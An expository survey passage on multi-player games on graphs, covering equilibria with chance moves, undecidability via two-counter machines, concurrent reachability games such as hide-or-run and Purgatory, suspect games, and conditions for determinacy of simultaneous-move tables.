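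Determinacy still holds as a statement about probabilities. The value of a vertex v for player i, written valᵢ(v), is the supremum of the winning probabilities she can guarantee against the coalition. Donald Martin, and Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth, proved that if her objective is Borel, the coalition can hold her to this value or as close to it as it likes. Both sides can come within any ε > 0 of their values with pure strategies. On finite arenas with reachability or safety objectives, both sides have positional strategies that achieve their values exactly.

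Threats then work almost as before. Call a pure strategy profile favourable if, after every history it can produce, each player's probability of winning is at least her value at that point. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that every Nash equilibrium has this property. Conversely, if the objectives depend only on what happens in the long run, adding threats turns any favourable profile on a finite arena into an equilibrium. For reachability and safety objectives, we first record in each vertex who has already won or lost. Without chance moves, we get the familiar condition that the agreed play never visits a loser's winning region while her result is open.

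As in the proof by Thuijsman and Raghavan, a player who deviates cannot move to a vertex where her value is higher, so she gains nothing. Everyone can see that she deviated because chance moves happen only at vertices that no player owns.

Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Jurdziński had used such threats in 2004 to show that these games have pure equilibria for ω-regular objectives. For Borel objectives, they showed that pure near-equilibria exist, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An exact equilibrium may not exist for these objectives, because a player may have strategies that come arbitrarily close to her value but none that achieves it.

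Ummels and Wojtczak found a mistake in the proof for exact equilibria, which assumed that the players can start from any optimal strategies. Suppose that Player 1 can either end the game at once, so that both players lose, or let Player 2 choose between two endings. Player 1 wins in both endings, and Player 2 wins in only one. Player 2's value at the start is 0 because Player 1 could end the game immediately, so all his strategies are optimal from the start, including the one that chooses the ending where he loses. That strategy can't be part of an equilibrium in which Player 1 lets him choose, because no threat can stop him from switching to the other ending. Ummels and Wojtczak repaired the proof by requiring strategies that remain optimal after every history.

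### When players have to be exactly indifferent

An equilibrium in which particular players win may require exact probabilities. In an example by Ummels and Wojtczak, Players 1 and 2 in turn can leave the game, and whoever leaves wins with probability 1/2 while the other two players lose. If both stay, Player 3 wins and chooses whether Player 1 or Player 2 wins with her. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, both are willing to stay, and she wins with probability 1. If she uses a pure strategy, one of them is sure to lose by staying and would rather leave.

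Ummels and Wojtczak use this effect to prove that constrained existence is undecidable in games with chance moves. They start from two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can increase or decrease two counters and test whether they are zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops. In the corresponding game, one player chooses the machine's instructions and the main player stores the counters as probabilities. She stores a counter with the value i as the probability 1/2ⁱ, so she has to halve this probability when the counter increases by one and double it when the counter decreases by one.

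Eight other players check the main player's updates to the machine's two counters. Each counter has two pairs of players, one checking the odd steps and the other the even steps. At certain points, the first player in a pair can quit and win with probability 1/3, and the second can quit and win with probability 1/6. The main player loses if either quits. Since the winning probabilities of the two players in a pair always add up to 1/2, both stay only if their chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6. The game is built so that this happens only if the main player has updated the counter correctly. She can win with probability 1 in an equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever.

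The proof uses ten players, or nine if the players must use pure strategies. No algorithm can even list exactly the games in which the answer is yes. For each of the ten coalition games, deciding whether a player's value exceeds a given number is still in NP. The difficulty is finding strategies that meet all the players' requirements at once.

The problem becomes decidable again if we specify for every player whether she must win with probability 1 or 0. For Büchi objectives, and for targets where the token stays once it arrives, it can be solved in polynomial time.

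Restricting players to memoryless strategies also makes the constrained problem decidable, but then an equilibrium may not exist. In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019), Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Mikhail Raskin describe a two-player turn-based game with chance moves in which each player wants to stay in a safe set. The game has a Nash equilibrium but no memoryless (or "stationary") one, which cannot happen without chance moves.

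Even deciding whether a memoryless equilibrium exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) prove this for both reachability and safety objectives in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. The constrained problem is equally hard, even on arenas without cycles, where backward induction quickly finds some equilibrium.

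Part of the difficulty is that the right probabilities may be irrational. For any probability p, Ummels and Wojtczak build a four-player game and consider the memoryless equilibria in which one particular player wins with probability 1. In these equilibria, another player's highest possible probability of winning is √p, which is irrational for p = 1/2.

Allowing small gains from deviation avoids the need for exact values. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice, Chatterjee and Thejaswini) gives an algorithm that finds a memoryless near-equilibrium if an exact memoryless equilibrium meets the required winning probabilities. The near-equilibrium may miss these requirements by up to ε. If only near-equilibria meet them, the algorithm may or may not return one.

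The algorithm must still handle extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues give a five-player game in which every suitable exact equilibrium uses probabilities so small that writing them out in full would take exponentially many digits. They therefore store probabilities in floating-point form, as a few leading digits and an exponent, which needs only polynomially many bits. The algorithm guesses a strategy profile in this form and then checks, for each player separately, whether she could gain more than ε by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

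## Why does determinacy fail when players move at the same time?

When players move at the same time, each chooses without seeing the other's current move. Each player may then have an answer to every move of the opponent but no single move that answers them all. In such a position neither player has a pure winning strategy, so the game is not determined. Mixed strategies restore a weaker form of determinacy, which concerns probabilities of winning, but it is often not enough to support the threats that produce equilibria in turn-based games.

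### Concurrent games and matching pennies

In a concurrent game, the token again moves along a finite graph, but at each vertex every player picks a move from a finite list, and their moves together determine the next vertex. A player controls a vertex if her move alone determines where the token goes next. A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which every vertex has a player who controls it.

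Plays and strategies are defined as before, but papers differ on what a history records. Avni and Murra include the players' moves as well as the vertices, while *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) lets strategies depend only on the vertices. The difference matters when players need to find out who broke an agreement.

Matching pennies is the standard example. At the starting vertex s, Players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. The token moves to t if the choices match and to n otherwise, and then stays there. Player 1 wants to reach t, and Player 2 wants to avoid it.

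If Player 1 chooses heads, Player 2 wins with tails, and if she chooses tails, he wins with heads. Each of his choices also loses to one of hers, so neither player has a pure winning strategy. There is no pure Nash equilibrium either, because Player 2 gains by changing his choice when the two choices match, and Player 1 gains by changing hers when they differ.

### Who has to reveal a move first

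The proof for turn-based games fails at one step. We can still compute an attractor of the target by adding, in each round, every vertex where Player 1 has a move that leads into the current set whatever Player 2 chooses. She wins from every vertex in the resulting set, because each of these moves lowers the rank as before.

Determinacy can fail at the vertices outside the attractor. At such a vertex, for every move of Player 1 there is a move of Player 2 that keeps the token outside the attractor. But to be certain of staying outside, Player 2 needs a single move that works against every move of Player 1. In a turn-based game these two conditions are equivalent, because only one player has a real choice at each vertex. In matching pennies, s lies outside the attractor of t, but Player 2 has no move that is sure to keep the token away from t.

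Avni and Murra turn this into a test by comparing a concurrent game with two turn-based versions of it. Player 1 announces her move first at every vertex in one version, and Player 2 announces first in the other. Each announcement leads to an intermediate vertex where the other player chooses, so both versions are ordinary turn-based games and are determined.

A player has a pure winning strategy in the concurrent game exactly when she wins the version in which she reveals her move first in each round. A pure strategy and the history together determine her next move, so an opponent who knows her strategy learns nothing from hearing the move. The same replies therefore defeat her strategy whether he chooses them before or after she announces her moves.

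The concurrent game is therefore determined from a vertex exactly when one of the players can win from there even if they reveal their moves first. Matching pennies is undetermined because whoever reveals first loses. For reachability and safety objectives, two attractor computations are enough to check this condition.

The test also works for two coalitions. Each coalition announces a joint move, and a pure joint strategy splits into one strategy for each member.

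### Values instead of winning regions

If Player 1 tosses a fair coin in matching pennies, she reaches t with probability 1/2 whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 can make sure that she does no better by tossing a fair coin himself. Knowing that she will toss a coin does not help him, because he does not know how it will land.

As in games with chance moves, her value at a vertex v is the highest probability of winning that she can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to. The weaker form of determinacy is the equation

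sup_σ inf_τ Pr(play(v, σ, τ) ∈ Ω) = inf_τ sup_σ Pr(play(v, σ, τ) ∈ Ω),

where σ and τ range over mixed strategies, and play(v, σ, τ) is now a random play. As with pure strategies in a determined game, committing first does no harm. The values of two players with opposed objectives therefore add up to 1.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the equation for a single round with finitely many moves. Hugh Everett proved it in 1957 for a class of games that includes all concurrent reachability games on finite graphs, and Donald Martin extended it to Borel objectives in 1998.

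Thuijsman's *Recursive Games* explains Everett's method, which turns each vertex into a one-round game. Player 1's payoff for each joint choice is the value of the vertex it leads to, and the value of this game must equal the value of the original vertex. For reachability, the values are the smallest numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy these equations and equal 1 at the target. We need the smallest because a non-target vertex whose only edge is a loop satisfies its equation with any number, but its value is 0.

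In a game called hide-or-run, for example, Player 1 is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and Player 2 has a single snowball.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | another round | she gets home |
| Player 1 runs | she gets home | he hits her, and she loses |

Let vₖ be the highest probability with which she can guarantee to get home within k rounds, so v₀ = 0. Suppose that k + 1 rounds remain and that she runs with probability p. If he throws, she gets home with probability 1 − p. If he waits, she can get home with probability p + (1 − p)vₖ. She does best by making the two equal, which gives

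p = (1 − vₖ)/(2 − vₖ)   and   vₖ₊₁ = 1/(2 − vₖ).

Her value is therefore k/(k + 1) for k rounds and 1 without a time limit.

In other games the value is irrational. One of Thuijsman's examples has two linked vertices, payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, and the value √2 − 1. Deciding whether the value of a concurrent reachability game exceeds a given number can be done in polynomial memory, but nobody has shown that the problem is in NP.

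### Three ways of winning

Player 1's value in hide-or-run is 1, but no strategy lets her win with probability 1. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways in which she can win from a vertex:

- She wins surely if some strategy of hers makes every possible play reach the target.
- She wins with probability 1 if some strategy reaches the target with probability 1 against every strategy of Player 2.
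- She wins with probability as close to 1 as she likes if, for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy of Player 2.

In a turn-based game without chance moves, all three mean the same. In a concurrent game they can all differ.

Suppose first that a mismatch in matching pennies returns the token to s, and the players try again. Player 1 still has no pure winning strategy, since Player 2 can predict every choice and choose the opposite. But if she tosses a fair coin in every round, the choices match with probability 1/2 each time, whatever he does. The probability that they have not matched after k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which tends to 0, so she wins with probability 1. She does not win surely, because an endless run of mismatches remains possible.

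In hide-or-run, suppose Player 1 runs with probability ε in every round, where ε is strictly between 0 and 1. If Player 2 never throws, she eventually runs with probability 1 and gets home. If he throws in some round, she runs in that round with probability ε, independently of everything that happened before. He has only one snowball, so he hits her with probability at most ε. She therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy of Player 2.

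No strategy gets her home with probability 1 against every strategy of his. As long as the game continues, she has hidden and he has waited in every round so far, so her strategy is just a list p₁, p₂, p₃, … of probabilities of running. If all of them are 0, he can wait forever, and she never gets home. Otherwise, let pₖ be the first positive one. If he waits until round k and then throws, he hits her with probability pₖ.

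| Game | Value for Player 1 | Surely | With probability 1 | As close to 1 as she likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, one round | 1/2 | no | no | no |
| Matching pennies with retries | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Hide-or-run | 1 | no | no | yes |

Player 2's reply in hide-or-run depended on her strategy, but he also has a single strategy that stops her from winning with probability 1. Suppose that he throws in round k with probability 1/(k + 1)² if the game is still going on. The probability that he would never throw is

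(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If she always hides, she therefore has probability 1/2 of not getting home. If she runs with positive probability in some round, he has a positive chance of hitting her.

He has to count the rounds to play this way, and no memoryless strategy would work. If he threw with the same positive probability in every round, she could hide until he had thrown, which would happen with probability 1, and then run safely. If he never threw, she could safely run at once. De Alfaro and colleagues show that no finite amount of memory is enough for him.

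De Alfaro and colleagues also prove that each way of winning is determined in its own sense: if Player 1 cannot win in that way from a vertex, Player 2 has a single mixed strategy that prevents it, whatever Player 1 does. An attractor computation finds the vertices from which Player 1 wins surely, in time proportional to the size of the game. The following procedure finds those from which she wins with probability 1, in quadratic time.

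1. Find the vertices from which Player 2 can be certain to keep the token away from the target forever, given the moves that Player 1 still has.
2. Delete these vertices, along with all vertices from which she cannot be certain to avoid them.
3. At the remaining vertices, delete every move of hers that might lead to a deleted vertex.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

From any remaining vertex, Player 1 wins with probability 1 by choosing at random among her remaining moves. She never leaves the remaining vertices, and Player 2 cannot be certain of avoiding the target, so she keeps getting new chances to reach it.

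In hide-or-run, the procedure first deletes the vertex where Player 1 has lost. Running might lead to that vertex, so the procedure deletes that move too. Player 1 can now only hide, and Player 2 can keep her behind the hill by waiting, so the procedure deletes the starting vertex. In matching pennies with retries, it deletes nothing, because every choice of Player 2 might produce a match.

### Why the safety player has an optimal strategy

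Player 2 always has a memoryless strategy that guarantees his value exactly. At each vertex he can play an optimal mixed move in the one-round game from Everett's method. Player 1's expected value at the next vertex is then at most her value at the current one. By induction, her expected value after any number of rounds is at most her value at the start.

We may assume that the token stays at the target once it gets there. The target has value 1, so the probability that the token has reached it within k rounds is at most her expected value after k rounds. For every k, this probability is therefore at most her value at the start.

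The same rule can fail for Player 1. In hide-or-run, the one-round game pays her 1 unless she runs while he throws, in which case it pays 0. Her only optimal move is to hide, which keeps her value at 1, but if he waits forever, she never gets home. In a turn-based game she could avoid this by always lowering the rank, but at the hill no move guarantees progress. Everett proved that for every ε > 0 she still has a memoryless strategy that comes within ε of her value.

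### How small the probabilities must be

In hide-or-run, Player 1 can win with probability 0.99 by running with probability 0.01 in each round. If Player 2 keeps waiting, this takes about 100 rounds on average. Linking several copies of the game makes the probabilities of running far smaller.

In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen describe such a game as a riddle about Dante in Purgatory. Dante starts on the first of seven terraces and wants to reach Paradise, above the seventh. Every day, Lucifer hides a penny showing heads or tails, and Dante guesses which. If Dante is right, he moves up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he returns to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

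Dante can reach Paradise with probability at least 3/4, but any strategy that guarantees this lets Lucifer keep him in Purgatory for about 10²⁵ years.

To see why, suppose there are three terraces and Dante accepts a risk of roughly ε. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be his probabilities of guessing tails on terraces 1, 2 and 3.

- If Lucifer hides heads on terrace 3, Dante loses there with probability p₃, so p₃ can be at most about ε.
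- If Lucifer hides tails on terrace 3, Dante gets past it only about once in every 1/p₃ visits, and each time he fails he has to start again. If Lucifer hides heads on terrace 2, Dante also risks losing with probability p₂ on each attempt. So p₂ can be at most about ε · p₃ = ε².
- If Lucifer hides tails on terraces 2 and 3, an attempt that gets past terrace 1 succeeds with probability p₂ · p₃ = ε³. If he hides heads on terrace 1, p₁ can be at most about ε · ε³ = ε⁴.

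With n terraces, the strategy that Hansen and colleagues construct guesses tails on the first terrace with probability ε to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, so each added terrace doubles the exponent. For seven terraces and ε = 1/4, this probability is (1/4)⁶⁴, or about 3 · 10⁻³⁹.

They prove that every memoryless strategy that comes close to the value must use probabilities of roughly this kind, which are doubly exponentially small in the number of vertices. The "patience" in their title is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability that a strategy uses. They also show that doubly exponentially small probabilities are enough in every finite concurrent reachability game.

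Such a number has exponentially many digits when written out in full, so an algorithm that prints a near-optimal strategy this way needs exponential time. Finding the vertices of value 1 takes only quadratic time, and in Purgatory these are all the vertices except the one where Dante has lost. Bertrand and colleagues describe a more compact way of writing strategies, due to Frederiksen and Miltersen. In each position, every move but one has a probability of the form c · εᵈ, where the number c and the integer d do not depend on ε, and the last move gets the remaining probability.

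In Purgatory, Dante's value is 1 whatever Lucifer does, so Lucifer's choices hardly matter. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, modify the game so that the safety player also needs tiny probabilities. Before each attempt to escape, a fair coin decides which player guesses and which hides the penny. If no attempt ever settles the game, the safety player wins. Each player's value is 1/2 at the start, and both need doubly exponentially small probabilities to come close to it. So the safety player's optimal memoryless strategy may be impractical to write down.

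### Which parts of a threat fail

Simultaneous moves cause trouble for the threats of the turn-based construction in several places.

A player may profit from deviating from an agreement before the others can react, because the others are still making their agreed moves in that round. Suppose the players of one-round matching pennies agree that Player 1 will choose heads and Player 2 will choose tails. Player 1 can choose tails instead and reach t immediately, so any punishment comes too late.

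The players may therefore have to agree on mixed strategies, and a single move does not show whether a player has deviated from one. This does no harm in matching pennies, because each player's coin toss leaves the other indifferent between heads and tails. But such an agreement relies on indifference instead of threats. In a turn-based game, the players can agree on any play that satisfies the condition on losers, without having to make anyone indifferent.

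An optimal strategy may also not exist. The turn-based construction starts by letting each player win from every vertex where she can, but in hide-or-run Player 1 has no strategy that secures her value of 1. The game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies with unlimited memory. Suppose σ and τ formed an equilibrium. Against τ, Player 1 could win with probability at least 1 − ε by running with probability ε in each round. Since this holds for every ε > 0, σ must already win with probability 1 against τ. But no strategy wins with probability 1 against all of Player 2's strategies, so Player 2 could gain by switching, which is a contradiction.

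The coalition may also be weaker than the single opponent in the coalition game. The game with Top, Left and Near becomes a concurrent reachability game if the token moves to Player 1's target whenever she would get 1. Her opponents can limit her probability of winning to 1/2 if they share a coin flip that she cannot see, but only to 3/4 if they randomise independently.

Everett's theorem treats the coalition as one player, so it gives Player 1 a value of 1/2. The theorem is correct for the two-player game, but her opponents cannot carry out the coalition's strategy. If the players agreed on a profile in which she wins with probability 0.6, she could deviate and win with probability 3/4, and the others could not stop her. Coordinating through public moves would not help, because Player 1 would see them too.

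### Equilibria when a player wants to reach a target

Any concurrent game that ends after a fixed number of rounds has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, by Nash's theorem. Without a time limit, an equilibrium may not exist when a reachability player faces a safety player, as in hide-or-run. That game still has near-equilibria. If Player 1 runs with probability ε in each round, she wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever Player 2 does, so neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

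The argument no longer applies if both players have targets of their own. Suppose that Player 2 wants to hit Player 1 and gets nothing from an endless wait. Then the game has an equilibrium in which she hides for as long as he waits, and he throws at once. She gets home, and he cannot gain by waiting because she would never run.

In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, Hansen and Raskin report an error in the claim that an adaptation of an example by Everett gives two reachability players a game with no equilibrium. The claim first appeared in a 2004 paper by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński, and Ummels and Wojtczak later repeated it. In 2019, it was still open whether every two-player concurrent game without chance moves has an equilibrium when both players have reachability objectives.

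Memoryless near-equilibria do not always exist for reachability objectives, although Alluwaym and colleagues credit the 2004 paper with showing that they do. A three-player game that János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and O. J. Vrieze published in 1997 leads to a counterexample. In each round, every player either stops the game or lets it continue, and the payoffs depend on who stops.

| Who stops | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
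|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who stops alone gets 1, but she gets 3 if the player before her in the cycle stops instead. If only Player 1 ever stops, Player 3 gets 0, so she would do better to stop in the first round, which gives her 1 whether or not Player 1 stops too. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that no fixed stopping probabilities form an equilibrium, or even an ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough.

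The game does have an exact equilibrium if the players can count rounds. Player 1 stops with probability 1/2 in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, Player 2 in rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and Player 3 in rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. Otherwise they let the game continue. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1.

If Player 1 stops in round 1, she gets 1. If she waits, Player 2 stops next with probability 1/2, which gives her 0. With probability 1/4 Player 3 stops after that, which gives her 3, and with probability 1/4 the cycle starts again, which gives her an expected payoff of 1. Waiting therefore also gives her 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 on average, so she is willing to toss a coin to choose between stopping and waiting.

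To turn this into a reachability game, Hansen and Raskin replace the payoffs with small simultaneous games in which players either win or lose. For example, the payoffs 3 and 1 are replaced by a game with a unique equilibrium, in which the two players win with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The result is a three-player concurrent game with only reachability objectives, no chance moves and no memoryless near-equilibrium. They also note a two-player example by Simon that leads to the same conclusion when chance moves are allowed.

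*Recursive Repeated Games with Absorbing States* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1996) shows that memoryless near-equilibria exist in a narrower class of games, those with two players and payoffs only at the end, where the token stays wherever it lands after leaving the starting vertex. The result does not extend to three players, to games with more than one vertex that the token can leave, or to exact equilibria.

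If players may use memory, near-equilibria exist in all two-player concurrent games with reachability and safety objectives. This follows from a theorem of Nicolas Vieille about games with long-run average payoffs. As of 2019, it was still open whether such near-equilibria always exist in games where three or more players receive arbitrary payoffs when the game ends.

### Equilibria when every player wants to stay safe

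Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth proved in 2002 that if all the players have safety objectives, exact Nash equilibria exist for any number of players, even with chance moves. In their equilibria, the players' choices depend only on the current vertex and on who has already lost, so n bits of shared memory are enough for n players.

Hansen and Raskin use a two-player game to show that some memory is necessary, and the same game illustrates what the memory is for. The players take turns choosing whether to quit or continue, starting with Player 1.

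- If Player 1 quits, both win with probability 1/2 and both lose with probability 1/4. Otherwise the game continues.
- If Player 2 quits, both win with probability 1/4 and both lose with probability 1/2. Otherwise the game continues.
- If Player 2 continues, he loses with probability 1/4, but the game goes on for Player 1.
- If the game never ends, Player 1 wins and Player 2 loses.

Suppose both players use memoryless strategies. If Player 2 never quits, Player 1 does best by never quitting either, and she is certain to win. Player 2 is then certain to lose, so he would do better to quit. If Player 2 quits with positive probability, the game is sure to end. Player 1 would rather end it herself, so she always quits, but then Player 2 would do better to continue and let her end it. So no memoryless equilibrium exists.

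In one equilibrium with memory, Player 1 always quits, and Player 2 always continues until he loses, after which he always quits. If Player 1 tried to win by never quitting, Player 2 would eventually lose, and his quitting would then give her a worse chance of winning than she has in the equilibrium. Carrying out this threat cannot make Player 2 worse off, because he has already lost by then.

Safety objectives also allow larger probabilities than reachability objectives do. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if all players have safety objectives, there is always a near-equilibrium whose probabilities are at most exponentially small. If at least one player has a reachability objective, some games require every player to use doubly exponentially small probabilities.

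## When can turn-based determinacy still be used in simultaneous-move games?

Turn-based determinacy is still useful when players move simultaneously, as long as they use pure strategies. One method is to translate the search for an equilibrium into a turn-based game between two new players. Another is to look for concurrent games that are themselves determined, because at every vertex one side can reveal its move first without being worse off.

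### Punishing a player nobody can identify

Suppose that a token is at a vertex s, and Players 1 and 2 choose at the same time whether to stay or leave. If both stay, they choose again. If either leaves, the token moves to x, and Player 3 then sends it to t₁ or t₂, where it remains. Player 1 wants to reach t₁, Player 2 wants to reach t₂, and Player 3 is indifferent.

Player 3 can punish either player if she knows who left s, by choosing t₂ if it was Player 1 and t₁ if it was Player 2. But if she sees only where the token goes, she does not know who left, and either choice rewards one of the two. Staying at s forever is then not an equilibrium outcome, although s lies outside both players' winning regions. It would be an equilibrium outcome if the players could see each other's moves.

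Bouyer and colleagues assume that players see only the vertices, which they consider realistic for distributed systems. Their two-player suspect game tracks which of the original players could have caused the deviations so far. Eve proposes a move for each original player, and Adam looks for a deviation that benefits the player who makes it. A position consists of a vertex v and a set P of suspects, which initially contains all the original players.

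1. Eve proposes a joint move at v, with one move for each original player.
2. Adam chooses the next vertex v′. If he chooses the vertex that the proposal leads to, he accepts it, and P stays the same.
3. If he chooses another vertex, a player remains in P only if she could have sent the token to v′ by changing her own move while the others kept theirs.

Fix a play ρ of the original game that we want to be an equilibrium outcome. Eve wins if every player who loses ρ and remains a suspect forever also loses the new play. If no suspects remain, Eve wins, because no single player could have caused what happened.

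Bouyer and colleagues prove that ρ is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when Eve can make proposals that produce ρ as long as Adam accepts them, and she has a winning strategy after any departure.

To turn Eve's winning strategy into an equilibrium, the players make the moves she would propose after each history. If one player deviates alone, that player always remains a suspect, and since Eve wins, the deviation does not help them. Conversely, given an equilibrium, Eve wins by proposing the moves it prescribes. Any player who remains a suspect forever could have produced the play by changing only their own strategy, so they cannot have gained.

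In a turn-based game, the owner of the vertex where the token leaves ρ is the only suspect after the first departure. The play then continues as the owner's coalition game, with Eve in the role of the coalition. With simultaneous moves, Eve may have to stop several suspects with the same strategy. In the game with s and x, she would have to propose t₁ or t₂ while both players are still suspects, so she loses.

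### A vote between two vertices

The following game has two vertices, s and t. At s, three players vote at the same time. If at least two vote yes, the token moves to t and stays there. Otherwise it remains at s and they vote again. Player 1 wants to avoid t, and Players 2 and 3 want to reach it.

Take the play that moves to t in the first round, which only Player 1 loses. Suppose Eve proposes that Players 1 and 2 vote yes and Player 3 votes no. If Adam keeps the token at s, Players 1 and 2 are suspects, since either could have prevented the move by voting no. Player 3 is not a suspect, because the token would still have moved to t if she had voted yes.

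Eve now proposes that Player 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. If Adam accepts, the token reaches t and Player 1 loses as before. If he keeps the token at s again, Player 1 is no longer a suspect, because the token would have moved to t whichever way she voted. Only Player 2 could have caused both departures, and he gains nothing by deviating because he already wins ρ. Eve therefore wins, and the play is an equilibrium outcome.

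Staying at s forever is also an equilibrium outcome, although Players 2 and 3 both lose. Eve proposes that everybody votes no in every round. If Adam moves the token to t, no suspects remain, because one changed vote is not enough to cause that move.

Matching pennies with retries also has two vertices, but it has no pure equilibrium. Player 1 wins if the two choices ever match. On a play that stays at s forever, Eve has to propose different choices for the two players in every round. Adam can then move the token to t. Either player could have caused this move, and Player 1 gains from it.

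Player 2 loses on any play that reaches t. Whenever Eve proposes matching choices, Adam can keep the token at s, and both players remain suspects because either one alone can turn a match into a mismatch. If Adam does this forever, Player 2 gains, and Eve can never rule out Player 2 as the deviator.

### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

A concurrent game may have no pure equilibrium, even if all the players have safety objectives. For example, one round of matching pennies is a game between two safety players if Player 1 wants to avoid n and Player 2 wants to avoid t. So we now have to ask whether a pure equilibrium exists at all, as well as whether there is one in which particular players win.

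The suspect game helps answer both questions because it is turn-based. If the original players have reachability objectives, Eve has the safety objective of never letting the token reach the target of any remaining suspect who loses in ρ. One attractor computation therefore finds all the positions from which Adam can show that a deviation benefits the player who made it. To find an equilibrium, an algorithm guesses a play that eventually repeats a loop and checks that the play stays outside this attractor.

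If the original players have safety objectives, Eve has several reachability objectives at once. For each loser of ρ, the token must enter a vertex unsafe for that player, or the player must stop being a suspect. Solving such a game takes time exponential in the number of suspects, so the algorithm checks only the positions that follow a departure from the guessed play, instead of solving the game from the start, when everyone is a suspect.

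These positions have few suspects compared with the size of the input. Each suspect must have had at least two moves at the vertex where the departure happened, so a table of the joint moves at that vertex has at least 2ᵏ entries for k suspects. This also means Adam and Eve can reach only polynomially many positions in the suspect game.

Bouyer and colleagues use this method to show that, when players move simultaneously, the constrained existence problem for pure equilibria remains NP-complete for reachability and safety objectives and P-complete for Büchi objectives. These results assume that the input lists every joint move. If the input describes the moves more compactly with logical formulas, the problem is PSPACE-hard for all three kinds of objective.

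Plain existence has the same complexity as constrained existence for each of these objectives. For reachability, Bouyer and colleagues start from the turn-based 3-SAT game, where one player chooses truth values and each clause player wins if her clause is true. Before this game, they add one round of matching pennies for each clause player. They also add a new player, D, who wants to reach the first vertex of the 3-SAT game.

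In her round, a clause player wins immediately if her choice matches D's; otherwise the token moves on. Since the strategies are pure, D can choose the opposite of what each clause player plans to choose, so every equilibrium outcome reaches the 3-SAT game. A clause player who loses there could have won by matching D's choice in her round. An equilibrium therefore exists only if all the clause players win, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

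### Vertices where one side can safely reveal its move

A two-player concurrent game is determined from a vertex exactly when one player can win even if they reveal their move first in every round. We can guarantee determinacy by restricting how the moves combine at each vertex. These combinations form a table with a row for each move of Player 1, a column for each move of Player 2, and the next vertex in each cell.

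Each next vertex in the table can be marked as good for Player 1 or good for Player 2. The table is determined if every such marking produces a row whose entries are all good for Player 1 or a column whose entries are all good for Player 2. The matching pennies table is not determined, because marking t as good for Player 1 and n as good for Player 2 produces no such row or column.

If one player controls the vertex, the table always passes. Some other tables also pass, including this one from *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021).

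| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | x | z |
| Row 2 | x | y | y |
| Row 3 | z | y | z |

Neither player controls the next vertex here. But however we mark x, y and z, at least two are good for the same player. For any two of the vertices, some row contains only those two, and so does some column. The player with two good vertices can therefore choose that row or column to ensure that the next vertex is good for them.

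If we swap the y in the centre with the z in the bottom right corner, the table is no longer determined. Suppose only z is good for Player 1. Every column now contains a z, so Player 2 has no safe column, but no row consists only of z, so Player 1 has no safe row either.

The voting game passes the test for every division of the players into two sides, because one side always has two votes and decides where the token goes. Each of its coalition games is therefore determined.

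### From single tables to the whole game

If the table at every vertex is determined, so is the whole game. In *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games*, Aghajohari, Avni and Henzinger (2019) prove this for reachability objectives by constructing a strategy for the safety player.

Suppose that Player 1 wants to reach a target and Player 2 wants to avoid it. The turn-based version in which Player 1 always announces her move first is determined, so we can divide the vertices into those from which she wins it and a set Y from which Player 2 wins it.

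Player 1 also wins the concurrent game from every vertex outside Y, since she can win even when Player 2 knows her move. Now let v be a vertex in Y. Mark each possible next vertex as good for Player 2 if it is in Y and good for Player 1 otherwise. If every entry in some row were good for Player 1, she could announce that row and win from v, which contradicts v being in Y. So no such row exists, and since the table is determined, some column has all its entries in Y.

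Player 2 chooses such a column at every vertex the token reaches. The token then never leaves Y, and Y contains no target vertices, so he wins without knowing Player 1's moves in advance.

The same argument does not work if we begin with the version in which Player 2 announces first. From a vertex where Player 2 loses this version, Player 1 has a row that keeps the token among such vertices, but the token could stay there forever without reaching her target. She would need rows that also lower her rank, which exist if the tables are determined for every marking, because we can mark the vertices of lower rank as good for her. The proof through the safety player needs the table at each vertex to be determined for only one marking.

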